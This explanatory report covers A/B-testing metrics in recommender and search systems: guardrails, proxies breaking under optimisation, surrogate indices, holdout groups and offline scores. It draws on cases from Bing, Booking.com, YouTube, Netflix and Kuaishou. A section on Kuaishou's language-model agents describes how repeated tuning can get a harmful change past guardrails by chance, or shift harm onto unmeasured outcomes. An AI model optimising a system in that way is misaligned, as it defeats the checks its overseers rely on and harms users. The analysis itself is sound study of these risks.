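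The change passes on reports if the team blocks only proven harm, because the interval includes zero. It does not pass yet if the team requires evidence that any harm is below the limit, because the true increase could be as high as 14%. Statisticians call the second approach a *non-inferiority test*. It is safer, but it needs many readers when events are rare. If 0.3% of readers file a report, each group produces only about 600 reports. For an 80% chance of clearing a change that does no harm, the app would need about 2 million readers in each group. With the 1% limit suggested earlier for these reports, it would need about 52 million, so a local app couldn't enforce that limit.

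The counter-metric shows the problem most clearly. For every 100 stories readers opened under the old ranking, they stayed with 80. Under the new ranking, the same readers opened 106 stories but stayed with only 78. The team should hold the launch and look at the headlines that gained the most clicks.

### Bing's metrics improved when its search results got worse

Microsoft once ran an experiment on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Management's main long-term goals for Bing included raising its share of all web searches and its revenue per search, so the faulty version looked like a great success.

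People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements also became more relevant compared with the bad results around them, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

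queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since fewer queries can mean that people found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing it only when users also complete their task. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. They made it a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

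Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. A faulty ranker raises queries per session to 2.2 and drives some people away, so that sessions fall to 9.5. Total queries still rise by 4.5%, to 20.9, but measuring sessions separately shows that people are using the search engine 5% less often.

Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for sessions per user in their account of the fault. The case is strong evidence that queries and revenue can mislead, but the argument for using sessions per user is based on reasoning about why people return.

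Sessions per user is also very hard to move. In *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi reports that the effects of thousands of Bing experiments on this metric were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.25%. An apparent improvement of 2% would be eight standard deviations from zero, so he would first look for a mistake. By the same figures, the news app's rule that sessions may fall by up to 1% would have blocked almost no experiments at Bing. A guardrail's limit therefore has to suit the size of the effects that experiments usually have on that metric.

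Running an experiment longer doesn't always make its estimates more precise either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage effect did not narrow as an experiment ran longer and included more users.

### Clicks that did not lead to bookings

Booking.com had an advantage over Bing because its own logs recorded the outcome it wanted. Bernardi and colleagues, who worked there, describe about 150 machine-learning models used in the company's products. The company judged these models by their effect on business metrics in randomised experiments, and better predictions did not necessarily bring in more business.

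One reason was that some models over-optimised for clicks, increasing them without increasing bookings. In an example from the Booking.com paper, a model learned to recommend very similar hotels. A person choosing between near-identical hotels has good reason to click on all of them, but may be no closer to booking one.

Bookings may stay flat because a model has over-optimised clicks, but Bernardi and colleagues give other possible causes. There may be no more business value to extract, or the new model may agree with the old one so often that few users see any difference. An experiment that records both clicks and bookings can help distinguish these causes, because a large rise in clicks with no rise in bookings suggests that the model has over-optimised clicks.

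A recent example also shows how few offline gains carry over to live tests. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes software agents that built and tested new recommendation models. Of 180 models that finished their runs, 104 beat a baseline on public datasets. This baseline was a simplified version of Kuaishou's production ranker, so it was easier to beat than the real system. The company tried 22 models in live experiments, and only 5 had positive results.

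Spotify has seen proxies fail in a similar way. Schultzberg, in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a 2026 post on the blog of the company's experimentation product, describes teams whose changes raised a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. His example is the number of songs people mark as liked. Better recommendations raise that number because people enjoy the music more. A bigger, pulsing like button raises it too, but the extra likes are little evidence of whether people will return. Schultzberg gives no data beyond the 20%, but the mechanism is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

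He recommends using several diverse proxies. Where a firm combines short-term signals into a prediction of a customer's lifetime value, he suggests tracking each signal separately and being suspicious if only one improves. Each signal then serves as a counter-metric for the others.

In 2012, YouTube shifted from clicks towards watch time, a proxy that is harder to fake. Suppose a video with a misleading thumbnail gets 200 clicks and people leave after 30 seconds, while an honest one gets 100 clicks and people stay for 4 minutes. The misleading video has twice as many clicks but only 100 minutes of watch time, against 400 for the honest one. However, watch time favours long videos. A three-minute repair video that solves the viewer's problem earns less of it than a rambling forty-minute video that the viewer abandons halfway through.

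YouTube says the switch increased retention in the long run, but clicks fell at first, so a strict guardrail on clicks would have blocked it. Guardrails protect whatever they measure, including a firm's old proxies and its usage figures. At Facebook, for example, a usage guardrail limited a change based on what users rated "bad for the world".

### The statistical cost of a wide dashboard

Firms tend to add more guardrails because no single one covers everything. If an app tests 20 guardrails at the 5% level, each has a 5% chance of signalling harm when there is none. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless launch is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

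That is an average of one false alarm per harmless test. Sigerson and colleagues cite more than 25,000 tests a year for Booking.com. If all of those changes were harmless and each test had 20 such guardrails, staff would face about 25,000 false alarms a year. They would probably learn to explain away real alarms as well as false ones.

Guardrails that move together produce fewer false alarms but add less protection, for the same reason that correlated metrics add little to a ranking score. A firm can measure the combined false-alarm rate with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Kohavi and colleagues recommend running these tests continuously. Each metric should show a statistically significant difference in about 5% of them. The share of tests in which at least one of the 20 metrics does so is the false-alarm rate for the whole dashboard, and it accounts for correlations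 between the metrics.

The simplest correction is to test each guardrail at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the tests then miss more real harm. A loss that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is detected only 38% of the time at the 0.25% level. Restoring the 80% detection rate takes slightly more than twice as many users.

Spotify gives metrics different roles in the decision, and a gain on one metric is rarely enough. In Schultzberg's account, a team checks whether the *success metrics* (the outcomes it is trying to improve) got better and whether every guardrail stayed within acceptable bounds. It then considers whether the whole scorecard suggests real value for users.

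How well such a rule works with many guardrails depends on what "within acceptable bounds" means. One option is to require a change to pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail. If each test has a 5% chance of clearing a change whose harm is exactly at the limit, adding guardrails doesn't raise that chance, because a harmful change must still pass the test on the metric it damages. So the tests don't need to become stricter.

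But a harmless change is now more likely to be blocked, because it must pass every guardrail. If each of 20 independent guardrails has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, only 1.2% of harmless changes will pass them all. For 80% to pass, each guardrail needs a 98.9% chance of clearing a harmless change, which takes about two and a half times as many users. So under either approach, a firm that adds many guardrails must run larger tests or accept more mistakes. This is a good reason to let only a few metrics block a change and use the rest for diagnosis.

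### What guardrails miss

A guardrail can't catch a harm that nobody listed. If the news app has guardrails for load time and reports but none for accuracy, a change that favours badly checked stories can pass every test. This is the same missing-attribute problem, but here the incomplete list is used to decide which changes launch, rather than how items are ranked.

Other harms don't show up in the logs. A reader who believes a false story may open it, finish it and return the next day, just like a reader who has learned something true. Reports and "see less like this" buttons catch some of these cases, but Cunningham and colleagues note that usage of these controls is often low and that some people use them much more than others. Report counts therefore mostly reflect the readers who tend to complain.

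Timing is also a problem because, as Bernardi and colleagues mention, some outcomes at Booking.com arrive only after the trip, such as whether the guest leaves a review. A ranker that favours disappointing hotels can therefore raise bookings in a test that ends before most guests have checked in.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a change reduces sessions by 10% for one reader in twenty and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by 0.5%, which is within the news app's 1% limit. When Booking.com compares two models, it looks at the cases where they disagree, so that users for whom nothing changed don't dilute the result. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but it doesn't help if the harmed minority is mixed in with many others whose results also changed.

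Even if every launch stays within its limits, small losses can add up over many launches. Kohavi and colleagues quote a figure of about 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, of which about 10% led to changes in the business. If a firm launched 1,200 changes a year and they reduced some measure of quality by an average of 0.01% each, the measure would fall by more than 11% in a year. A stricter limit on each launch would not prevent this, because each loss is far smaller than the noise in an ordinary test. The firm has to measure the combined effect, for example with a holdout group.

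### Software agents that tune against guardrails

Until recently, the number of engineers limited how many changes a firm could try. Kuaishou now uses language-model agents to propose ranking changes, write the code and analyse the live experiments. *AgentX* reports that each agent "worker" ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. Over three weeks, three workers turned 374 ideas into 100 live experiments and 10 changes fit to launch. The company credits the changes to its main feed with a cumulative 0.561% gain in the time users spent in the app.

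The system has three levels of guardrail. Severe deterioration blocks a change, moderate deterioration sends it to people for review, and some metrics are only monitored. The report doesn't give the numerical limits. Each business area has its own guardrails, a few others apply across areas, and a combined score weighs losses on some objectives against gains on others. A change with a large benefit can go ahead despite moderate damage if it passes an exception review. Kuaishou says this design keeps good changes from being rejected because of noise. It also reintroduces the weakness of the weighted sum, in which a large enough gain can offset harm elsewhere.

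Review before the live test screened out few risky ideas, so detecting harm was left almost entirely to the live experiments. Of the 268 ideas that failed review, only about three failed because of a weak hypothesis, a guardrail risk or a likely null result. Most of the others ran into conflicts on the testing platform or needed data that wasn't available.

Running many experiments also produces some winners by chance. If none of the 100 changes had any effect and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly positive, two or three would still have passed. That is well short of ten, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the results. But if the 0.561% comes from the same tests that selected the winners, it is probably too high, which would be an example of regressional Goodhart in launch decisions.

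In one case that *AgentX* describes, the agents ranked videos higher if people shared, saved or replayed them. Watch time per person rose by 0.034%, and a separate measure that Kuaishou calls "user watch time" rose by 0.021%, but neither gain was statistically reliable. The number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and some measures of diversity also fell. The agents concluded that bait-like videos attract shares too, so they redesigned the formula to reward only values above a threshold and to vary the reward with how active the user was. In the second test, user watch time rose by 0.071%, and *AgentX* describes the user-experience guardrails as stable. The explanation is sensible, but the side metrics had now influenced the design, so they were no longer fully independent checks on it.

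Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe another Kuaishou system, which puts guardrails directly into the objective that it tunes. In simplified form, it scores each variant as

utility = weighted gains on core metrics − λ × weighted losses on guardrails

where λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. The agent first multiplies every observed change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. Suppose sales rise by 3% with full confidence, and a guardrail falls by 1.2% with a confidence of only 0.3. If the other weights and λ are all 1, the fall costs the variant 0.36 points instead of 1.2. Uncertain harm therefore counts for less, whereas in a non-inferiority test uncertainty counts against the launch.

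The system's stricter checks come before deployment, when automated judges treat guardrails as hard constraints and human experts can stop a variant that poses a risk to the whole system. The experts don't change the agent's strategies or judge their benefits.

In a live trial on Kuaishou's short-video shopping service, the agent tested five variants in eight days, each on 10% of traffic. The last one increased the value of sales by 4.8%, with an interval from 2.4% to 7.3%. Human experts had reached 2.7% after ten rounds of tuning over 14 days, with an interval from −0.2% to 5.6%, so it is uncertain whether the agent did better. The agent's variants ran for only one or two days each. Kohavi and colleagues warn against reading much into the first few days of an experiment, when the estimated effect can show a strong but meaningless trend.

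The final variant's estimates were positive on all four guardrail metrics, which Jiang and colleagues report as gains, but all four intervals include zero. The intervals rule out losses of more than about 0.4%, which is useful evidence of safety but doesn't show that anything improved. The second variant's estimates were negative on all four guardrails, and those intervals also include zero, so the apparent recovery between the second round and the fifth may be real or mostly noise.

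Repeated tuning can get a harmful change past a guardrail by luck alone. Suppose every variant an agent tries lowers retention by 0.3%, and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 0.3%. Each variant then has a 16% chance of showing no loss. The chance that at least one looks harmless is 58% after five independent tests and 97% after twenty. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the one with the best readings will therefore usually find one that passes, even though it lowers retention as much as the rest.

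Tuning can also shift harm to outcomes that nobody measures. The four guardrails in the shopping trial were watch time, sales from live streams, and the platform's total sales and orders. None of them measures whether buyers regretted their purchases. In the final variant, the value of sales rose by 4.8% but the number of orders by only about 1.1%, so most of the gain apparently came from more expensive purchases. Buyers may have been happy to spend more, but an agent that learned to push overpriced goods could produce the same figures. A final test on new users after tuning stops would expose lucky guardrail readings, but to detect regret the firm would need to measure something else, such as returns or what buyers say a month later.

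## What do held-out outcomes and long experiments catch?

A holdout group lets a firm measure the total effect of a year of launches, including losses that were each too small for a single test to detect. Suppose the local news app keeps 100,000 randomly chosen subscribers on its January ranker for a year, while everyone else gets each new change as it launches. In December the app compares their renewal rate with that of 100,000 other subscribers. If about half of all subscribers renew, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 percentage points. If a hundred changes each lowered the renewal rate by a hundredth of that, the comparison would probably detect their combined effect.

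The comparison doesn't show which changes did the damage, so the app's team would have to run separate long tests on the most likely causes. Engineers must also maintain the old version for the holdout group, whose users miss a year of improvements.

Renewals can serve as a held-out metric here only if nobody uses them to choose between rankers. If a team checks renewals after every launch and reverses the changes that look bad, renewals become another launch criterion. The team will then keep some changes because renewals looked good by chance, as happens when an agent tunes repeatedly against guardrails. Checking renewals once or twice a year, in a holdout group, keeps them more independent of launch decisions.

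Firms can also hold out content instead of people. Meta delays acting on a small sample of rule-breaking content for up to seven days to measure what enforcement achieves. A week may be long enough to count how many people see the content, but it is too short to show whether they eventually leave the platform.

### How a surrogate index predicts the long run

A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year can't keep them all going until December. It can instead build a *surrogate index*, which is a model that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run measurements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, describe a simple version that Netflix tried. Analysts take users whose behaviour they have already recorded for 63 days and fit a formula that predicts each user's daily average over the whole period from the first 14 days:

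predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the outcome on day 1, and the β's are weights that the analysts estimate from the data. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new 14-day test. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. Netflix's version is a form of autosurrogate because it uses only early values of the outcome it predicts. A wider index would add other metrics, such as clicks or searches.

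The estimate is correct only if the change affects the long-run outcome entirely through the short-run measures. The weights must also reflect cause and effect, and they must still hold for the new test's users and the kind of change being tested. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent ranking change breaks the first condition by definition, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

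When these conditions fail, an index can get the sign of the effect wrong, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose that in the news app's records, each extra click in a reader's first week goes with 0.5 more visits in the sixth month. A new ranker that favours clickbait adds 0.4 clicks in the first week, so the index predicts 0.2 more visits. But people with more free time both click more and return more, and an extra click itself causes only 0.1 more visits. The clickbait also makes readers trust the app less, which reduces visits by 0.15 and doesn't show up in first-week clicks. The true effect is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.15, or a loss of 0.11 visits. Without the loss of trust, the index would have overstated the gain but still had the right sign.

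Real data can mislead in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard. Analysts who used a range of standard methods to estimate the long-run effects from non-experimental data often got biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. Such errors are easy to miss because a surrogate index tends to produce narrow confidence intervals, which allow for statistical noise but not for the chance that the index's assumptions are false.

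### Two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix

Zhang and colleagues re-examined 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which contained 1,098 new versions, to find out how often a short test would change a decision. For each version, they compared the index's result after 14 days with the effect measured over 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether the effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. Relying on the index would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly harmful over 63 days.

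The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted no effect would have agreed that often. The 95% is also slightly inconsistent with the other reported shares. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, and the 7.5-point difference from 79% would alone limit agreement to 92.5%. The two readings also share data, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

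The figures for launches are more informative. Of every 100 versions that the 63-day results justified launching, Netflix would have launched 65 by using the index. It would also have launched about 17 others whose 63-day gains were not significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile because Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests and would need only 53% more to make up for the missed winners. Their argument assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones and cost little to test.

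The study's main limitation as evidence about over-optimisation is its length, because harm that begins in the third month cannot appear in 63 days of data.

### Changes whose effects reversed

Sigerson and colleagues brought together experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates them because reversals make better stories. Kohavi and colleagues, for example, could not find any Microsoft experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

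The workshop identified three areas where reversals are more common. One is "hyper-monetisation" in games, where a company squeezes more revenue out of players until they leave. Another is pricing for things people book ahead. A travel site that raises its prices for August stays in May may lose bookings that week but still sell the rooms in July at the higher price. The third, changes to content quality or relevance, matters most for ranking and includes the best-known cases.

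| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
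| Bing deliberately worsens its results | Sessions per user up for three days | Sessions per user down, significantly so after almost two weeks |

Relying on early results alone could have led Facebook, YouTube and Bing to favour short-run usage over quality. Facebook would have dropped useful quality terms and gone back to sending more notifications. YouTube would have abandoned its demotion of tabloid videos, and Bing could have mistaken a worse ranker for a better one.

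The evidence varies a lot in strength. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the loss was. It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the original change, because the comparison would also include the effect of any quality measures Facebook added for everyone else during those two years. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Facebook's own analytics team reported the result for notifications.

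A related case at Instagram suggests why sending fewer notifications can work. Instagram had used a model that predicted which notifications people would click. Such a model favours people who open the app every morning anyway, even though a notification doesn't change what they do. Instagram switched to modelling the incremental effect, which compares what people do with and without a notification. This change avoids a causal form of Goodhart's law. Meta (2022) reported that it then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, but it gave no long-run figures.

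Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, give by far the fullest account of these experiments. For 47 days in early 2011, Microsoft ran a test on 2.2 million people in which about half got an older, weaker ranker. It scored about 3 points lower on a standard scale based on human judges' relevance ratings. From the first day, people with the weaker ranker needed more searches to finish a task, and distinct queries per session rose by over 2%. But sessions per user also rose for three days before they began to fall. Over the whole experiment, the average number of days people used the search engine fell by about 0.3%, from 4.515 to 4.500.

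The effect on some people was much larger than that small average. Most users look only at the top few results, which were often the same under both rankers. Song and colleagues therefore selected about 5,000 users in each group who had entered at least one of roughly 450 queries whose top results had become much worse. After seeing the bad results, users of the degraded ranker had 5% fewer sessions within days, and as much as 20% fewer at the worst point, than users of the normal ranker who had entered the same queries.

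They also began to use the search engine mainly for easy tasks, such as finding the website of a company they could already name. Such searches rose from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%. Their click-through rate dropped at first and then recovered, because easy searches usually end in a click. A team that watched only this metric would have thought the problem was going away while people were using Bing less.

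### Whether the prediction needs more metrics

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate, the short-term value of the same metric a firm wants to predict in the long term. If a firm wants to know how a change will affect daily active users in six months, adding clicks, likes and comments to this week's daily active users may barely change its decisions. For ordinary changes, this counts against the idea that tracking more engagement metrics will better predict long-term effects.

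But the experts mostly judged success by whether the short and long tests led to the same decision, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. They also listed cases where autosurrogates do badly. Monthly active users has no one-week version, for example, and a travel site records few bookings per person. Autosurrogates can also fail for new products and where a firm can trade engagement for revenue.

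Retention also responds slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half of its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only about 15% of it is present on day 7, and detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. This delay is a strong reason to look for a faster signal.

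In the quality cases, the autosurrogate was misleading. Early watch time at YouTube predicted the wrong direction for later watch time, and early sessions at Bing did the same for later sessions. But another metric at Bing, the query success rate, fell as soon as the results got worse. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

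Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether each regular user would have more or fewer sessions in the fourth week than in the third. Given only session counts from earlier weeks, it did little better than chance. With 60 features, including clicks, abandoned queries and session length, it was right 72% of the time. Predicting a user's sessions is a different task from predicting an experiment's effect, so this result doesn't contradict the experts. Both results fit the view that an extra metric helps when it measures something that retention is slow to reflect. Quality scores can do this, and so can survey answers that predict return visits.

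A firm that wants a wider index has to find the right weights for its metrics. The experts preferred to learn these from past experiments because ordinary user records do not separate cause from habit. Learning them this way requires at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the index. For example, a firm with 15 suitable long experiments cannot learn separate weights for 20 metrics from those experiments alone, and each metric it adds increases the shortage.

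Experiments can also make a useless metric look predictive. Suppose a firm runs 100 tests of changes that do nothing. In some, the group with the change will by chance contain more heavy users, so it will have more clicks and more return visits. Across the 100 tests, clicks will seem to predict return visits. Analysts can correct for this by randomly splitting each test's users into two halves, then comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on return visits in the other.

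Netflix has enough tests to make a wider index practical. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used data from past experiments to build a new proxy, a weighted sum of several metrics. Netflix estimated that, across 123 past tests, launching changes according to the new proxy would have raised its main long-run metric more than using the old one. It has since computed the new proxy for 257 tests. The company deliberately chose the 123 tests to resemble future ones, and most were attempts to raise engagement through changes such as better recommendations. The result therefore supports using a combined metric mainly for familiar kinds of change.

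A wide index is also hard to explain to the people who use it. Sigerson and colleagues report that decision-makers often want to know why a surrogate moved and lose trust in one that nobody can explain. A team that understands each component is also more likely to notice when a gain comes from clickbait.

### When teams aim at the surrogate

A surrogate that predicted well in the past can fail once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant gave an example in which past experiments show that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, so a team that wants good results sends everyone a notification every seven days.

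Suppose that in past tests, a 1% rise in day-7 users went with a 0.8% rise in day-60 users, because the changes tested had made the app more useful. The new notification raises day-7 users by 5%, so the surrogate predicts a 4% rise on day 60. But the extra users on day 7 opened the app because of the notification, which isn't sent on day 60. The true effect that day may be zero, or negative if the notifications have annoyed people.

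A long test with a badly chosen end date would miss this too. Day 63 is a multiple of seven, so a test that counted users only on that day would record another spike. Averaging over all 63 days, as Netflix did, would dilute the spikes but not remove them. Weekly notifications could raise average daily use for as long as they continue, whether or not people find the extra visits worthwhile, so they could inflate the long-run metric as well as its surrogate.

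The experts generally agreed that a surrogate index performs well only for the class of experiment that produced it. An index learned from notification tests may be very misleading for a ranking change, and even for notifications, old tests go out of date as the notifications change. This is a problem for a firm that optimises hard, because optimisation tends to produce changes unlike any it has tested before, and the problem grows with the strength of the optimiser. In his introduction to *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, a 2013 post by Craswell and Radlinski, the Bing executive Harry Shum remarked that once learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of stand-in for user satisfaction strongly influences the results they return.

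### Testing proxies and blending them with the target

Even a proxy that is right on average may be wrong for particular groups. For example, more watch time might mean that new users will stay but that regular users are growing tired of the app. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score for proxies that combines how closely the proxy's effects track the long-run effects across experiments, how often the two have the same sign, and how many user segments are "fragile". A segment is fragile if the proxy's effect in that segment has the opposite sign to the long-run effect on all users.

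Amudala tried the score on 80 simulated tests, 50 made from public advertising data and 30 from KuaiRec, a public dataset of short-video viewing. In the advertising data, 13% of segments were fragile for the best proxies. In the video data, the same proxies got the overall direction right in 97% of tests, but 68% of segments were fragile, so in a typical test the proxies got the direction wrong for more than three of the five groups of users.

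This is hard to interpret because the definition leaves out the long-run outcome for the segment itself. If a change helps most people but harms heavy users, a proxy that falls among heavy users is correct, yet the score counts it as a failure. Some of the sign changes may also be noise, since Amudala did not correct for testing many segments.

*PROXIMA* also reports that launch decisions based on the best proxies were correct 98.4% of the time. But launching was the correct decision in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests, so a rule that launched everything would have scored the same. Choosing the proxy with the highest correlation also gave the same score. Amudala acknowledges that the simulated tests lack the variety of a real company's experiments. The data can show that an average hides differences between segments, but not that the score prevents bad launches.

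Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers tests that measure both a proxy and the metric the firm really wants to raise, its "north star". The north star is usually the better guide but the noisier one. Chou proposes to base the launch decision on a weighted average:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The best value of a depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the measured effect on the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy should get most of the weight. As the test grows, the weight should shift to the north star. A stricter launch threshold favours the proxy, because only precisely measured metrics can pass it, so a firm that demands stronger statistical evidence may end up relying more on the less relevant metric.

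Larger tests can make a team that looks only at the proxy more likely to launch changes that do nothing for the north star. In the main case of Chou's simulations, where the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy-only rule launches about 28% of such changes when each group has 1,000 users and about 45% when each group has 20,000. A larger test detects movement in the proxy more reliably, but the proxy alone can't show whether that movement matters to the north star. The blended rule launches fewer of these changes as tests grow.

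Chou then applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best blend gave 52% of the weight to clicks and 48% to plays. At 25 million, plays got about 90% of the weight. Below about 2 million, clicks got all the weight, so this method would not protect smaller tests against clickbait.

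Every blend that gave some weight to both metrics had higher estimated gains than either metric alone. These estimates come from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so new experiments would provide a stronger check. Plays, like clicks, are a form of engagement. The blend may stop a team from raising clicks at the expense of plays, but it can't detect a change that raises both and leaves viewers worse off.

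### What long experiments leave out

The workshop's view that reversals are rare depends on a small and selective set of long experiments. Teams usually stop a test early if its effects are very large, whether good or bad, and firms reserve expensive holdouts for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues say teams are especially quick to end tests that look bad. Changes that would start badly and end well are therefore the hardest to observe. If YouTube had dropped its demotion of tabloid videos after three weeks, nobody would have learned that watch time recovers. The experts themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

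Even if reversals occurred in only 1% of tests, a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year would get 100 results that pointed the wrong way. These would be concentrated in changes to content quality, where over-optimisation is most likely to do damage.

Short experiments also miss people who have already been driven away. Active users are the most likely to enter a test, and someone who doesn't open the app during the test may not be counted. A holdout group can include these people if the firm selects it before the changes begin and keeps counting members who stop visiting.

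Even a perfect holdout group cannot isolate how publishers respond, because it compares only users. Suppose the news app's new ranker leads most local papers to write clickbait headlines. Subscribers on the January ranker get their stories from the same papers, so they see more clickbait too. Headlines get worse for both groups, so the difference between the groups understates the harm. A firm could detect this more easily by changing the ranking in only some cities, if each city has its own publishers.

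Even a well-run long experiment shows effects only on the outcomes the firm chose to measure. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020, for example, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. This is good evidence that the platforms' usual ranking, which relies heavily on predicted engagement, keeps people coming back, but it doesn't show whether the extra time was good for them.

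## Do offline ranking scores agree with user studies?

In search, offline scores mostly agree with user studies when one ranker is much better than another, but small offline gains often make no measurable difference to users. There is much less evidence on recommenders, and it suggests weaker agreement.

### How an offline score works

A live experiment takes weeks and may expose people to a worse ranker, so teams usually begin with *offline evaluation*, running the new ranker on stored data without showing anyone the results. For a search engine, the stored data form a *test collection* of fixed documents, a set of queries, and human assessors' labels for how relevant each document is to each query. Many researchers use collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations.

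A formula then turns the labels into a score. One of the most common is *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG. As Scholer (2012) explains in a set of slides, each result earns a gain that depends on how useful it is, a discount reflects the effort of reading down the list, and normalising makes different queries comparable. In one standard version,

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

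nDCG = DCG ÷ (DCG of the best possible list)

where g₁ is the gain of the first result, g₂ that of the second, and so on.

Suppose a reader searches the local news app for "bus timetable changes" and gets three results. The first is the clickbait story, which an assessor has labelled 0. The second is the council's new timetable, labelled 3, and the third is a short news summary, labelled 2. If no other document is relevant, then

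DCG = 0/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 2.89

best possible DCG = 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26

nDCG = 2.89/4.26 = 0.68

Swapping the first two results raises the score to 0.94. But because the score is normalised, a list of the best three documents in the collection would score a perfect 1.0 even if all three were labelled 1 and would not help the reader much.

Most of the older studies used *mean average precision* (MAP), which needs only yes-or-no relevance labels. Each relevant result is given the share of results down to that point that are relevant. The average precision for a query is the sum of these shares divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. In the bus search, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.58. It would be 0.29 if the collection held two more relevant documents that the ranker had missed. MAP is the mean of average precision over all the queries.

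### Better scores without clearly better results

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) tested whether a ranking method that scores better offline also helps people search, in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* They first tried several formulas for weighting query words on 14 old TREC topics, and the best raised average precision by 81% over a standard baseline. Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students searched a *Financial Times* archive on six new topics, using the baseline for three and the best formula for the other three. They had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

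The searchers found 33% of the known answers with the baseline and 39% with the new formula. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic. On a topic about falling birth rates, the new formula more than quadrupled average precision, but the searchers did no better with it than with the baseline.

This experiment is weak evidence that offline gains don't reach users, though later work often cites it for that claim. When Hersh and colleagues scored both formulas on the six new topics, the offline gain was only 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' gain of 18.2%. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from noise. A rough calculation from the p-value puts the true difference anywhere between 4 percentage points worse and 16 points better.

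The fall from 81% to 17.6% is more relevant to over-optimisation. The researchers chose the formula because it scored highest on the old topics, so part of its lead was probably luck, as in regressional Goodhart. But two close variants had gained 65% and 70% on the same topics, so luck in choosing among the three can't explain most of the fall. Hersh and colleagues suggest that the gain also shrank because the new topics had about three times as many relevant documents, which made it easier for the baseline to do well.

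Turpin and Hersh then repeated the comparison with factual questions. *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that 24 people used two systems with MAP scores of 0.27 and 0.35, and did not answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring one.

In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) gave 30 people artificial result lists for 50 topics, with mean average precision (MAP) ranging from 55% to 95%. MAP had no significant relation to how long people took to find one relevant document. When the task was to find as many relevant documents as possible in five minutes, people given lists with higher MAP found slightly more.

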